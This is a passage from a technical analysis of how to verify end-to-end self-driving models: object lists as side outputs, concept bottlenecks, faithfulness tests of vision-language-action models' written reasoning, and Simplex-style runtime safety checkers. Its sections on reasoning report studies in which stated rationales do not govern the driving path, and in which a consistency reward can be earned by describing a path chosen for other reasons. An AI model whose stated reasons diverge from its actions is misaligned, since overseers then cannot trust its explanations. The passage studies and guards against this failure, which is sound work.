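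The opposite can happen with a person under a large umbrella, who gives u = 0.2 and v = 0.9. The list is empty, but the car stops. Hu and colleagues show a similar UniAD drive, in which the plan remained reasonable although the tracker missed some objects. They present this as a strength, and it does benefit the people in the road. But it also means that a safety case can't use a test of the list, whether passed or failed, to show whether the car is safe.

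In tests, published models collide much more often with road users they have detected than with ones they have not detected. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined simulated episodes in which another road user threatens the car. The planners DiffusionDrive and SparseDrive had detected the threat in 95.9% and 95.8% of their collisions, respectively. On recorded drives, *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) found that 71% to 85% of collisions by planners such as UniAD involved detected objects, and 10.6% to 20.7% involved undetected ones.

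Both papers use a lenient standard for counting detections. The simulation study required the model to find the road user only half of the time at distances of 5 to 35 metres, so some of these cases would still fail the crossing requirement. But DiffusionDrive crashed even though its planner received the detections as part of its input. Its training had included detecting road users, yet in Yang and colleagues' open-loop test at 8 metres per second, its plans hit the pedestrian in 7.6% of cases with the pedestrian visible and 9.2% with the pedestrian erased.

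The object head still helped locate the fault. Detection was working, so the researchers in the simulation study froze the perception layers and retrained only the planning layers. With a monolithic model, they would not have known which layers to freeze.

### Requiring the plan to agree with the report

The two kinds of output support different requirements:

| Requirement | Bottleneck output | Side output |
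|---|---|---|
| The list contains every pedestrian within 27 metres | Engineers can test it, and the planner can rely on it | Engineers can test it, but a pass does not show that the car will brake |
| Given a correct list, the planner avoids everyone on it | Engineers can feed lists to the planner and test it alone | Engineers cannot test it alone, because the planner reads learned vectors |
| The plan keeps its distance from everyone on the list | Follows from the planner's requirement above | Engineers have to check it on the plans themselves |

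The last row is a *consistency requirement*, and it makes a side output much more useful. Let e be the largest error allowed in a reported position and d the clearance that the car must keep from real people. The requirement is then:

distance(plan at time t, reported position of i at time t) ≥ d + e, for every reported person i and every planned moment t

With d = 1 metre and e = 0.5 metres, the plan must stay at least 1.5 metres from every reported pedestrian. If the list includes every real pedestrian, and each reported position is within 0.5 metres of the true one, the plan stays at least 1 metre from all the real pedestrians. This is assume-guarantee reasoning again, with one requirement on the list and another on the plan, and it works even if the planner never uses the list.

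A computer can check consistency without labels, so a developer could run the check on every kilometre a fleet records. In the example of the person with the bag, the check would fail immediately. VAD's L_collision loss already penalises similar disagreements during training, which can reduce them but does not rule them out.

The argument has three weak points. An empty list is consistent with any plan, so the requirement is worthless without a separate test of the list. The head and the planner share most of their layers, and if those layers miss a pedestrian, the list and the plan will agree and both be wrong. Finally, e has to cover errors in the forecast as well as in the current position. A pedestrian walking at 1.4 metres per second who unexpectedly stops will be 4.2 metres from the forecast position after three seconds. An allowance that large would forbid most driving in a city, so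 a developer would have to apply the strict limit only to the next second or so and repeat the check with every new frame.

Passing the check in tests also doesn't guarantee that the next plan will pass. For that, the check has to run in the car, along with something that can intervene when a plan fails, such as Waymo's separate layer for validating trajectories.

The reverse requirement, that the car brake only for something on the list, is less useful. It may be right for a car to slow for a puddle or a police officer's gesture, even if the list has no field for either. Engineers can log such slowdowns for review, but they shouldn't forbid them.

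### Concept bottlenecks and their cost

Designers can build a real bottleneck into a learned model. A *concept-bottleneck model* has the form f(g(x)), where g turns an image x into scores for concepts that people have named, and f computes the output from those scores. *Driving through the Concept Gridlock* (Echterhoff, Yan and colleagues, 2023) presents one for driving. Its g uses CLIP to score each image against as many as 643 short descriptions, such as "a pedestrian crossing". Its f takes the scores from a series of frames and predicts the steering angle or the distance to the car ahead.

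They compared concepts with ordinary learned features from three image networks: ResNet, a Vision Transformer (ViT) and CLIP's image encoder. Comma is a set of commutes, mostly on highways, and the figures are average errors:

| What f receives from the image | Steering, Comma | Distance, Comma | Steering, nuScenes | Distance, nuScenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet features | 0.03 | 3.79 | 5.87 | 26.5 |
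| ViT features | 0.06 | 5.23 | 3.75 | 1.31 |
| CLIP features | 0.03 | 7.95 | 0.57 | 5.46 |
| All 643 concepts | 0.7 | 0.97 | 1.89 | 4.21 |
| 100 concepts picked at random | 0.27 | 0.22 | 0.52 | 0.51 |

For steering on the highway, the error with all the concepts is 23 times the error with the best learned features, and with 100 concepts it is nine times. For distance on Comma, the concepts did better than all three sets of learned features, but an earlier model with learned features and a different f reached 0.28, close to the best concept result. The nuScenes results vary too much to support a general estimate. All of these results come from predictions on recordings, and nobody drove a car with the model.

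The bottleneck also leaks, so f can use information that the concepts don't name. It receives the car's recent speed, steering angle and distance to the car ahead, which may be enough to predict the next values well. The concept scores can also carry unrelated information. If the score for "clear skies" dipped slightly in left-hand bends, f could learn to steer by it. The concepts are also often wrong. Human raters judged all three of the leading concepts correct in only 23% of cases on nuScenes and 19% on Comma. None of the concepts gives a position in metres, so the model could not meet the crossing requirement even if every score were right.

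*UniTeD* (2026) gives some idea of how much performance is lost by strictly separating perception from planning in planners that output whole trajectories. Its joint design scored 2.8 PDMS points more than a version that kept the two separate, which the paper attributes to less information being lost between them. In *Explainable deep learning improves human mental models of self-driving cars*, Kenny, Dharmavaram and colleagues (2024) report no loss of performance when they put a layer of concepts around a black-box planner and ran it on a real car. As intended, the layer helped the person behind the wheel anticipate what the car would do. Verifying a requirement on the car is harder, because it needs concepts with measured error rates.

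### Waymo's objects and embeddings

Waymo's hybrid driver is the main industrial example of a system with both learned vectors, which the company calls embeddings, and explicit outputs. In the design that Waymo published in December 2025, the explicit outputs are objects, semantic attributes and road-graph elements, which describe the lanes and how they connect. Waymo claims three benefits for them:

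- **Checks while driving.** The car can use them to validate the correctness and safety of what the model produces.
- **Simulation.** Waymo can describe a simulated world compactly in terms of objects and roads, then use generative models to turn that description into camera and lidar data.
- **Scoring.** They provide verifiable feedback on how well the system drove, both for evaluation and for reinforcement learning.

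All three are plausible. It is easy to calculate whether a simulated car hit a pedestrian if the simulation includes the pedestrian's position, but very hard to tell from a learned vector.

However, information can reach the plan without appearing in any object's description, because the component that fuses the sensor data sends both objects and embeddings to the one that generates the trajectory. The example of the person with the bag therefore applies to Waymo's cars in principle. Waymo chose this design because it considers a fixed set of variables insufficient for good driving. Understanding AI could get little detail from the company about how it represents objects, but the article's author suspects that the system resembles MoST, a 2024 Waymo research model that computes a learned vector for each object. If so, an engineer would know which pedestrian a vector belongs to, but not everything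 it encodes.

Waymo's account gives no miss rates, position errors or detection ranges for the objects its cars report. It describes no experiment that removed or altered the explicit outputs to see whether the trajectory changed, and it omits how often the plan and the reported objects disagree. The cars run smaller models trained to imitate larger ones. Waymo says the smaller models mirror the structure of the larger ones, but does not say how much accuracy their object reports lose. The company reports more than ten times fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers, over more than 100 million miles. That is strong evidence about the whole car, but an outside engineer could not use it to check whether perception detects a pedestrian at 27 metres.

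## Can a driving model's written reasoning be used as a check?

Some driving models describe a scene in sentences instead of a list of objects. A *vision-language-action model* takes in camera images and text, and outputs text and a trajectory. At the crossing, it might generate "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk" and then a path that stops. This sentence looks like something an engineer could check, by comparing the stated cause with the scene and the stated decision with the path. A sentence can also describe a puddle or a wave of the hand, which an object list may have no field for.

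The sentence gives no position or speed, but an engineer could use a log to find how far away the pedestrian was when the sentence first appeared. The engineer could then require, for example, that the sentence appear before the car is within 27 metres of the pedestrian. Whether this requirement would affect the driving depends on how the path is related to the text.

### How Alpamayo produces a sentence and a path

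NVIDIA's Alpamayo models are a prominent example. NVIDIA advertises their reasoning as a way to "Build Interpretability Into Driving". The first of them, described in NVIDIA's *Alpamayo-R1* (2025), works in three steps:

1. An encoder turns the camera images into tokens, the units that a language model processes. The car's recent motion is added in the same form.
2. A vision-language model called Cosmos-Reason generates the reasoning, one token at a time.
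3. A separate network generates a path for about the next six seconds. It reads the values that the language model has stored for the images, the motion and the reasoning.

The third step has access to both the text and everything the text was based on, so the reasoning is a side output. In NVIDIA's speed test, the whole computation took 99 milliseconds, including 70 to generate 40 tokens of reasoning.

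### Labelling the reasons for a manoeuvre

Recordings show what a driver did but not why, so NVIDIA had to add the reasons. Its Chain of Causation dataset contains 700,000 labelled video segments. Human labellers first watch the two seconds before a manoeuvre and list what might influence it, such as a pedestrian or a red light. They then watch the next six seconds and choose the driver's decision from a fixed set, with at most one about speed and one about steering, and write a sentence linking the decision to the causes they listed. People label or verify roughly a tenth of the data, and models such as GPT-5 label the rest by a similar procedure.

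Listing the causes first prevents labellers from citing events that had not yet happened, but they already know what the driver did when they write the explanation. In a human-scored study, *Deferred Exposure of Future Trajectories for Verifiable Reasoning in Autonomous Driving VLMs* (2026) found that explanations written with the future path visible were less faithful to the causes in the scene and more often contained severe hallucinations. NVIDIA's two stages should reduce this problem, but the labeller is still guessing at the driver's reasons.

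*Neuro-Symbolic Drive* (2026) takes its training paths from a rule-based planner. The planner's internal record shows which constraints and safety checks determined each path, so the reasons don't have to be guessed. But a network trained to reproduce both the path and the reasons could still arrive at the path in some other way.

### Rewarding agreement between text and path

Imitating labelled examples did not make Alpamayo-R1's paths reliably match its reasoning, so NVIDIA added reinforcement learning, in which the model generates several outputs and training favours those with higher rewards. For one reward, another AI model grades how well the reasoning matches the label, from 0 to 5. For a second, which measures consistency, a program converts the path into simple manoeuvres, such as "gentle decelerate" or "steer left", and compares them with the behaviour described in the text. This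 reward is 1 if both speed and steering match, and 0 if either doesn't or if the program can't interpret the text. A third reward covers the path itself, including collisions.

NVIDIA tested the rewards on a small version of the model:

| Training | Average distance from human path | Reasoning grade | Consistency | Close encounters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 2.12 m | 3.1 | 0.62 | 6.9% |
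| With reasoning reward | 2.19 m | 4.5 | 0.53 | 5.8% |
| With reasoning and consistency rewards | 1.92 m | 4.5 | 0.85 | 6.2% |
| With all three rewards | 1.94 m | 4.4 | 0.83 | 3.7% |

In the second row, rewarding good reasoning alone raised the grade by almost half, but the paths matched the text less often, so judging a model by its explanations can mislead. The consistency reward corrected this, but at a score of 0.83, the text and the path still disagree, or the program can't interpret the text, in about one case in six. The comparison is also coarse, so a path that slows gently but still reaches the pedestrian could count as consistent with "decelerate".

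NVIDIA also reports that reasoning improves driving. On difficult recorded scenes, the best of the reasoning model's six paths was on average 0.868 metres from the human driver's, compared with 0.994 metres for a model trained to output only paths. A model that output short manoeuvre labels without explanations reached 0.928 metres, so about half of the gain did not require explanations. In 75 simulated scenarios, the car left the road in 11% of cases with reasoning and 17% without. Close encounters fell from 4% to 3%, a difference well within the margin of error.

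These gains do not show that the path depends on the text. Training on reasons also changes the layers that process images, much as training with an object head does. Better image processing can then improve the path and the text separately. The survey *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026) warns that a faster model may keep the performance gains from training on reasoning without keeping the reasoning faithful.

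### Taking the reasoning away

Song, Huai and colleagues (2025), in *More Than Meets the Eye?*, tested what a driving model depends on by removing one kind of information at a time. They built their dataset, DriveMind, from nuPlan, a collection of real drives. DriveMind has about 50,000 samples from 61 types of scenario. Each sample has camera images and a text description of the car's current motion, past positions and route. GPT-4.1 wrote the reasoning, with access to the true state of the scene and the path the human driver took.

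They trained a separate copy of a 7-billion-parameter model for each combination of inputs and outputs. The table shows nuPlan scores out of 100 for driving over three seconds:

| Reasoning | Images | Text about the car | Open-loop score | Closed-loop score | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Motion, past positions, route | 92.6 | 92.4 | 2.2% |
| No | Yes | Motion, past positions, route | 92.6 | 92.6 | 2.6% |
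| No | No | Motion, past positions, route | 92.9 | 92.5 | 2.5% |
| Yes | Yes | Motion, route | 82.8 | 87.9 | 5.1% |
| Yes | Yes | None | 54.6 | 79.2 | 6.6% |

Removing the reasoning made almost no difference, but removing the text about the car caused a steep drop. Song and colleagues also replaced the decision in one trained model's reasoning with an incompatible one from another scene, without changing the model. Its scores stayed at 92.4 and 92.2. Further training with reinforcement learning did not help either. They propose the *Reasoning-Planning Decoupling Hypothesis*, that training produces reasoning as a by-product, while the path comes mainly from the car's motion, past positions and route.

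The third row of the table weakens this evidence, because a model without cameras scored as well as the others even though it could not stop for a pedestrian who steps out. Like VAD's scores on recorded drives, these scores mostly reward continuing as before, so they could hardly show whether reasoning matters in the few scenes where it should. The path could also have changed without affecting the score.

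Another of their experiments is more persuasive. They mirrored the car's past positions, so that a drift to the left became a drift to the right, but did not change the images. In every output they inspected, the reasoning still suited the scene, for example by supporting a left turn, but the path went the other way, so an engineer who read only the text would have approved the output.

Song and colleagues exaggerate when they call reasoning and planning almost entirely disconnected. When the model generated a path, its final layer directed 19% of its attention to the reasoning, 27% to the text about the car and less than 2% to the images. Attention weights measure where a network takes information from, not what effect it has, but 19% is a reason to test further.

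### Questions and contradictory rationales

*CausalDriveBench* (Chembu, Rao and colleagues, 2026) tests whether models can tell which things in a scene affect the car. Suppose the car drives through a green light while a pedestrian waits at the kerb and a van is parked at the roadside. The light is *active* because it affects the car's behaviour now. The pedestrian is *dormant* because they would affect it if they stepped into the road. The van is a *distractor*. The benchmark has 7,285 questions about these differences and 1,000 *counterfactual trajectories*, which are reference paths for altered versions of a scene, such as one where the light is red.

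They tested ten driving models and three general-purpose ones. The best, NVIDIA's general-purpose Cosmos-Reason-2, answered 70.6% of the questions correctly, compared with 45.8% for guessing. Four driving models did worse than guessing, including Alpamayo-1.5, a later model in NVIDIA's line, which scored 36.9%. Some of the low scores may reflect formatting, since the scoring program counted any answer it couldn't read as wrong.

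Models that gave more correct answers did not predict noticeably better paths. Across the 13 models, the correlation between the share of correct answers and path error was about −0.1, which isn't statistically significant. But with so few models, the true value could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.5. A comparison between models also can't show whether any one model's path depends on its own text.

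For the counterfactual trajectories, the researchers described the change in words and left the images as they were. Some models barely reacted to the words. ORION, for example, produced essentially the same path in 98.7% of cases. A weak reaction isn't always a fault, because if the text mentions a red light and the cameras show a green one, a driving model arguably should rely on the cameras.

In its most direct test, *CausalDriveBench* replaced the models' reasoning. The researchers took a scene in which the car accelerates through a green light and inserted five rationales in turn. These called for caution because of a pedestrian, emergency braking for a red light, faster driving, a left turn and a right turn. They also hid the images, the car's past motion or both from the models.

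When images and motion were available, the five rationales produced nearly the same path. The path from OpenREAD, a driving model, began to vary with the rationale only when the images were masked. Alpamayo-1.5's path did not vary with the rationale in any configuration, and removing its reasoning altogether made no visible difference as long as it had the images and motion. But the experiment covered only one scene and four models, two of them general-purpose, so Chembu and colleagues rightly call it an existence proof.

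### Editing the model's own sentences

Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on hundreds of scenes. They let each model generate its reasoning, edited the text, and let the model compute a path from the edited version with the same images. Any change of wording might disturb the path a little, so they also tried a paraphrase with the same meaning and subtracted its effect:

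effect of an edit = shift in path after the edit − shift in path after a paraphrase

The shift is the average distance between the old and new paths at matching times. For scale, they also measured how far each path moved when they blanked the cameras. In the table, "decision changed" means a language model rewrote the sentence to give a different decision, such as moving right instead of left. The last column shows how often the path in the unedited outputs ended on the side stated in the text.

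| Model | Text deleted | Decision changed | Decision changed, relative to blank cameras | Path ended on the named side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoVLA | 0.67 m | 0.26 m | 10% | 66 of 74 |
| ORION | 0.18 m | −0.02 m | None | Too few cases |
| Alpamayo-R1 | 0.22 m | 0.48 m | 15% | 59 of 121 |
| Alpamayo-1.5 | 0.01 m | 0.64 m | 19% | 71 of 155 |

Alpamayo-1.5 therefore does respond to the content of its reasoning. This contradicts the result from the single green-light scene, but the 349 recorded events are much better evidence than one scene. Two other ways of changing the decision had effects of 0.48 and 0.60 metres.

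It is harder to tell how much the written reasoning affects the driving. If a car at 50 km/h stopped instead of driving on, its position after six seconds would differ by about 60 metres. Changing the decision in Alpamayo-1.5's reasoning moved the end of its path by an average of only 2.1 metres more than paraphrasing did. But many of the edits concerned small sideways movements, for which a metre might be a full response, so we can't tell from the average how often the path followed the new decision.

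AutoVLA shows that a model's path can agree with its text without depending much on the text's meaning. Its paths nearly always went to the side named in the text, yet deleting the text moved them more than twice as far as changing the decision stated in it. The model would score highly on a consistency check like NVIDIA's. The text and the path probably agree because both follow from the same images and instructions.

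The two Alpamayo models have the opposite problem. Their paths responded to changed decisions but ended on the side named in the text only about half of the time, as often as expected by chance. This may be partly because the measure uses only the end of the path. If a car moves left around a parked lorry and then follows a bend to the right, it ends up on the right even though the text correctly said left.

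### Tighter training and uses in debugging

Developers can reply that these results apply only to current training methods, and there is some evidence for this. According to Manalu and colleagues, the released Alpamayo-R1 was trained without reinforcement learning and responded clearly to only one kind of changed decision, while Alpamayo-1.5 was trained with it and responded to all three. They consider reinforcement learning the only difference between the two models, but NVIDIA's *alpamayo 1 5 10b* (2026) lists a newer language model, Cosmos-Reason2, for version 1.5, so reinforcement learning may not explain all of the improvement.

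Other designs try to strengthen the link between reasoning and path directly. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) has the model propose manoeuvres, reason about their consequences and revise them before it generates a path. *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?* (2026) makes faithfulness a training objective and compares it with four other reward designs. Both approaches are reasonable, but a model can also earn a reward for agreement by describing a path it chose for other reasons. Chembu and colleagues suspect that the consistency reward is why Alpamayo-1.5 scored 34 percentage points lower than Cosmos-Reason-2 on the causal questions, but they did not retrain a model without the reward to test this.

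Text can also help engineers even if it doesn't affect the path. Manalu and colleagues digitally removed objects that the models had named as reasons, and the new reasoning no longer mentioned them. The text is therefore some evidence of what the network registered, much like a probe's reading. An engineer could search a fleet's recordings for drives in which the text mentions a pedestrian and the car doesn't slow down. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) proposes a runtime monitor that checks for such mismatches on the road.

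It is less informative when the text doesn't mention a pedestrian. NVIDIA's labellers include only the causes that influence a decision, so a model trained on their labels may leave out a pedestrian it has detected but doesn't need to react to. The text is therefore a poor substitute for an object list that must contain everyone within range.

### A test for "yield to the pedestrian"

Suppose a developer wants to rely on the requirement that the reasoning must include an instruction to yield whenever a pedestrian is crossing. This constrains the driving only if the instruction makes the car stop. The developer can test this on recorded approaches to crossings where the model drives on:

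1. Keep the images, motion and route the same, and replace the model's sentence with "Stop to yield to the pedestrian in the crosswalk". The new path must stop before the crossing.
2. Replace the original sentence with a paraphrase. The path must stay almost the same, because otherwise the stop in step 1 might be a reaction to any change of wording.
3. Count the paths that stop in time instead of averaging how far they move. As with the classifier for bends, showing a failure rate below 1 in 1,000 would take about 3,000 varied scenes without a failure.

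The developer should let the text add a reason to stop but never cancel one. If a pedestrian is in plain view and the model writes "The path ahead is clear", the car should still stop. If the car's path depended entirely on the text, any omission in the text could cause a collision. A similar omission caused one in simulation, when Apollo's planner lost a pedestrian from its object list.

Passing this test would show only the link from the sentence to the path. The developer would also have to show, on labelled scenes, that the sentence appears in time whenever someone is crossing. Together, the two results would form an assume-guarantee argument like the one for an object list.

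The emergency-braking rationale in *CausalDriveBench* was a single trial of step 1, with a red light instead of a pedestrian, and neither Alpamayo-1.5 nor OpenREAD braked. A later model could do better, but the result would apply only to the network tested. NVIDIA released the weights of its larger Alpamayo 2 Super in August 2026, according to NVIDIA's *LLM Info*. The model is meant to teach smaller models that run in the car, according to *NVIDIA introduces 32-billion-parameter Alpamayo 2 Super model for level 4 robotaxi development*. Those smaller models may reproduce its sentences without the same link between the sentences and the path, so developers would have to test each one.

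## Can a separate safety checker carry the requirements instead?

Probes, object heads and written reasoning all need evidence about the learned model itself, and retraining can invalidate that evidence. Engineers can instead leave the model unverified and put a simpler component between it and the car's controls. The model outputs a trajectory, and this *safety checker* accepts it, changes it or replaces it with its own manoeuvre. If the trajectory goes through the crossing at 50 km/h and the checker detects a pedestrian in the way, it brakes the car, even if nobody knows why the model made the mistake.

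### The Simplex architecture

The idea comes from control engineering. In 2001 the computer scientist Lui Sha published a paper called "Using Simplicity to Control Complexity". As Crenshaw (2008), in *Architecture Reference Models for Early Safety Analysis*, recounts, it describes a system that switches between a high-performance controller and a high-assurance one. This design, known as the Simplex architecture, has three parts:

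- **The advanced controller** performs well but is too complex to verify.
- **The baseline controller** performs less well but is simple enough to prove safe.
- **The decision module** chooses which of the two controls the system.

The baseline controller can be very simple. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) gives the example of Auto GCAS, which keeps aircraft from flying into the ground. Its baseline controller is a single predefined manoeuvre that rolls the aircraft and pulls it up.

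The difficult part is deciding when to switch. *A Distributed Simplex Architecture for Multi-Agent Systems* (2020) calls a state *admissible* if it breaks no safety constraint, and *recoverable* if the baseline controller can keep the system safe from then on. Suppose a pedestrian is standing in the lane 20 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h. The state is admissible because the car has not hit anyone, but it is not recoverable because the car needs 23 metres to respond and stop. The decision module has to switch to the baseline controller earlier, with a margin for what can change before its next check. At ten checks a second, the car moves 1.4 metres between checks, so braking must begin when the pedestrian is at least 24.4 metres away.

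Engineers can then make an assume-guarantee argument about the checker, its perception, the brakes and the car, without including the learned model. *A Component-Based Simplex Architecture for High-Assurance Cyber-Physical Systems* (2017) extends the approach to systems with many components and checks their assume-guarantee contracts while the system runs. The argument includes no claim about the advanced controller, so it still holds when that controller is updated. *S3A* (2012) lists safe upgrades of the complex controller among the benefits of Simplex.

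Even the baseline controller need not be proved safe in advance. Mehmood, Sheikhi and colleagues (2021) replaced that proof with run-time checks in *The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS*. In one of their case studies, neural networks flew groups of simulated F-16s and occasionally issued unsafe commands, but the architecture provably prevented collisions.

### A following distance that a computer can check

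A checker for cars needs rules that it can evaluate on every proposed trajectory. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Mobileye introduced in 2017, supplies several. Yu and colleagues used its safe following distance to set their limit on position errors. The formula is:

d_min = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ (2·b_r) − v_f² ÷ (2·b_f)

Here v_r is the speed of the rear car, which the checker protects, and v_f is the speed of the car in front. During the ρ seconds it takes to respond, the rear car might accelerate at up to a. It then brakes at b_r or harder, while the front car brakes no harder than b_f. If the result is negative, the minimum distance is zero.

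Suppose both cars are doing 50 km/h, with ρ = 0.5 seconds, a = 2 m/s², b_r = 6 m/s² and b_f = 8 m/s².

| Term | Calculation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Travel before braking | 13.9 × 0.5 + ½ × 2 × 0.5² | 7.2 m |
| Rear car's braking | 14.9² ÷ (2 × 6) | 18.5 m |
| Front car's braking | 13.9² ÷ (2 × 8) | −12.1 m |
| Minimum gap | | 13.6 m |

If the model's trajectory would reduce the gap to 10 metres, the checker rejects it. The test takes a few multiplications and works for a driving model of any size, whereas bound propagation needs the model's weights and may take hours.

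But the checker still relies on perception for the gap and the front car's speed and lane, although the car can measure its own speed at the wheels. If the front car is actually travelling at 40 km/h, the minimum gap is 17.9 metres. A checker that overestimates the front car's speed by 10 km/h, the largest velocity error that Yu and colleagues would allow, accepts a gap 4.3 metres too short.

For a stationary obstacle, the last term is zero and the distance is 25.7 metres. If perception again needs 0.3 seconds to confirm a detection, it must start detecting the obstacle about 30 metres away. That is slightly more than the 27 metres derived for the modular stack, because RSS allows for the car speeding up before it brakes. The checker therefore needs the same kind of perception requirement as the modular stack.

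The guarantee also depends on the chosen limits. If a lorry in front hits a bridge pillar, it decelerates at far more than 8 m/s². If the rear car can brake at only 4 m/s² on a wet road but the front car might still brake at 8 m/s², the minimum gap rises to 22.8 metres. The checker therefore has to detect a wet road or always assume one.

### NVIDIA's second stack in the Mercedes CLA

NVIDIA's checker for the Mercedes-Benz CLA includes an entire second driving system. In a January 2026 keynote, transcribed in Rev's *NVIDIA at CES 2026* (2026), chief executive Jensen Huang said of the end-to-end model, Alpamayo, that "nobody knows until you drive it forever that it's going to be perfectly safe". NVIDIA therefore runs a conventional stack alongside it, designed to be fully traceable. A "policy and safety evaluator" lets Alpamayo drive when it has high confidence that the model can do so safely,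 and otherwise hands control to the conventional stack.

NVIDIA (2025) describes a similar arrangement in a product brief. A modular stack with perception, prediction and planning supplies a fallback plan, and safety guardrails output either a validated end-to-end plan or the fallback. Kani writes in *NVIDIA DRIVE AV Raises the Bar for Vehicle Safety* that the two stacks provide redundancy in sensing, planning and execution.

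This checker needs almost everything a modular stack does. NVIDIA's safety report describes conventional driving software that runs more than 20 neural networks at once and detects obstacles, drivable space, traffic lights, stop signs, intersections, stop lines and lane edges. If the CLA's second stack is similar, its planner may be traceable, but its perception is still learned. Engineers can specify a detection range and a miss rate for that perception, but they still face the same difficulties in specifying "pedestrian".

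Much depends on the evaluator, and Huang did not explain how it measures confidence. If its estimate came largely from Alpamayo, a confident mistake would never trigger the fallback. The fallback must also handle the scenes that Alpamayo handles poorly, which are likely to be unusual. A conventional stack can fail in such scenes too, as one did in the Tempe crash, which involved a person pushing a bicycle across a dark road.

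For now, a human supervises both stacks. Constellation Research's *A look at how Mercedes Benz, Nvidia collaborated on autonomous vehicles* (2026) quotes Mercedes's chief executive calling the system Level 2, which means the driver remains responsible, and InsideEVs reports that drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. In April 2026, the system was available in China, and launches were planned for the United States that year and Europe in 2027 (Driving Vision News, 2026). But Heise's *On the road in the Mercedes CLA with Level 2++* reports that Mercedes works with a different supplier, Momenta, in China, so NVIDIA's description of its two stacks does not apply to the cars sold there.

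### Waymo's validation layer

Waymo's cars have no human driver to take over. An onboard validation layer checks every proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic laws, and acts as a "hard backstop" if a trajectory breaks a limit or risks a collision. Waymo calls the layer independent but also "AI-based", and says it incorporates reinforcement learning and reasoning inspired by generative AI.

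This differs from the original Simplex design, whose checker is simple enough to verify. A limit such as a minimum distance can be exact even if a learned component checks whether a trajectory meets it, but engineers must then show that those checks are correct.

The layer needs the positions and motion of other road users to check for collisions. It also needs lanes, signs and the state of each traffic light to check traffic laws. Waymo's explicit objects and road elements could supply much of this, but Waymo states that the decoder that generates the car's trajectory also produces "signals for trajectory validation". If the layer relies on those signals, or on objects from the same sensor encoder, an error there can affect both the plan and its check. The layer may still be separate software with separate rules, but it would be less independent than a layer with its own perception. Waymo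 gives no figures for how often the layer rejects a trajectory or how often those rejections are wrong.

### openpilot's limits on commands

The checker in openpilot, an open-source driver-assistance system from comma.ai, needs no information about the road. It runs on a microcontroller between the main computer and the car, and blocks commands that exceed fixed limits. The company's documentation page *Safety* gives two main requirements. The driver must always be able to retake control immediately by pressing the brake or the cancel button, and the car must not change its trajectory too quickly for the driver to react. At the steering limit, the car takes 0.9 seconds to move 1 metre sideways.

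*Understanding the openpilot Safety Model* explains that the system's functional safety does not depend on the neural network at all, so users can replace the network without changing the safety code. Engineers can test the limits in that code exhaustively, and the results hold for any driving model.

The limits leave a driver little time to react, though. If the sideways acceleration is constant, a car that moves 1 metre in 0.9 seconds moves 2.8 metres in 1.5 seconds, which Ghalan and colleagues consider a typical reaction time to a surprise. That would put most of the car in the next lane, although a driver with both hands on the wheel may react sooner. Limits can also restrict a correct response. In 2018 comma.ai capped braking at 3.5 m/s², which makes a false stop less dangerous but increases the braking distance at 50 km/h from 16 metres to 28.

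openpilot's checker would let the car drive on at the crossing, because holding a steady speed breaks no limit. The design is based on the assumption that in a Level 2 system "doing nothing is always a safe option", since the driver is watching the road. The driver has to detect the pedestrian, so openpilot monitors the driver's attention with a camera. A driverless car cannot use this design alone, because it has no driver to watch the road.

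| Checker | What it needs to detect | Perception requirements that return |
|---|---|---|
| NVIDIA's second stack | Obstacles, free space, lanes, signs and lights | Nearly all those of a modular stack |
| Waymo's validation layer | Road users and whatever the traffic laws refer to | Those needed for collision and traffic-law checks |
| openpilot's command limits | Pedals, buttons and the driver's attention | None about the road |

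### Synergistic Simplex

A checker can also have its own simple perception and use selected outputs from the learned model. Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues (2026), in *Synergistic Simplex*, worked out when this is safe. They started from an earlier design, Perception Simplex, whose safety layer groups lidar points by their geometry and brakes to a full stop if the learned model has missed an obstacle. This layer does not classify obstacles, so it responds to a wheelchair user and a mannequin in the same way.

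The lidar method comes with a proved condition. It is certain to detect an obstacle of height y at distance x if:

y ≥ k·x + b

The constants k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. With invented values of k = 0.02 and b = 0.3 metres, a child 1 metre tall is certain to appear on the list at 35 metres, which is far enough to stop from 50 km/h. A box half a metre tall is not certain to appear until it is 10 metres away, so a car that must stop for such boxes has to drive more slowly. Engineers can prove this perception requirement, provided the sensor works and the obstacle is stationary.

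Perception Simplex often brakes unnecessarily because it has no lane information. *Synergistic Simplex* adds two-way communication between the safety layer and the learned driver. When the safety layer finds a violation, it first sends the violated constraint, such as the obstacle's position, to the learned driver, which then produces a new plan. If the new plan also fails the check, the safety layer brakes. Bansal and colleagues prove that the chosen action always satisfies the constraints if the check never approves an unsafe action and a safe fallback always exists.

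In the other direction, the safety layer may use some outputs of the learned model. Whether it may use a given output depends on how the function that produces it is connected to the learned obstacle detector:

- **Independent functions** neither feed the detector nor depend on it. The safety layer may use their outputs. The example is lane detection.
- **Upstream functions** feed the detector. The safety layer must not use them, because one fault could then disable both the detector and its check.
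- **Downstream functions** depend on the detector. The researchers exclude these because they would create a loop that their analysis does not cover.

With lane positions, the safety layer can brake for an obstacle in the car's own lane, release the throttle for one in an adjacent lane, and ignore obstacles elsewhere. If the lane positions are correct, a missed obstacle in the car's lane still triggers the brakes, so the original guarantee holds.

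If the lane estimate is wrong as well, the new design is riskier than the old one. Let f₁ be the probability that a lane error leads to an unsafe action directly, f₂ the probability that a missed obstacle does, and f₃ the probability that a lane error misleads the safety layer. If both the lanes and the obstacle are wrong, the probabilities of an unsafe action are:

| Design | Formula | If f₁ = f₂ = f₃ = 0.5 |
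|---|---|---|
| Perception Simplex | f₁ | 50% |
| Synergistic Simplex | f₁ + f₂f₃ − f₁f₂f₃ | 62.5% |
| Learned model alone | f₁ + f₂ − f₁f₂ | 75% |

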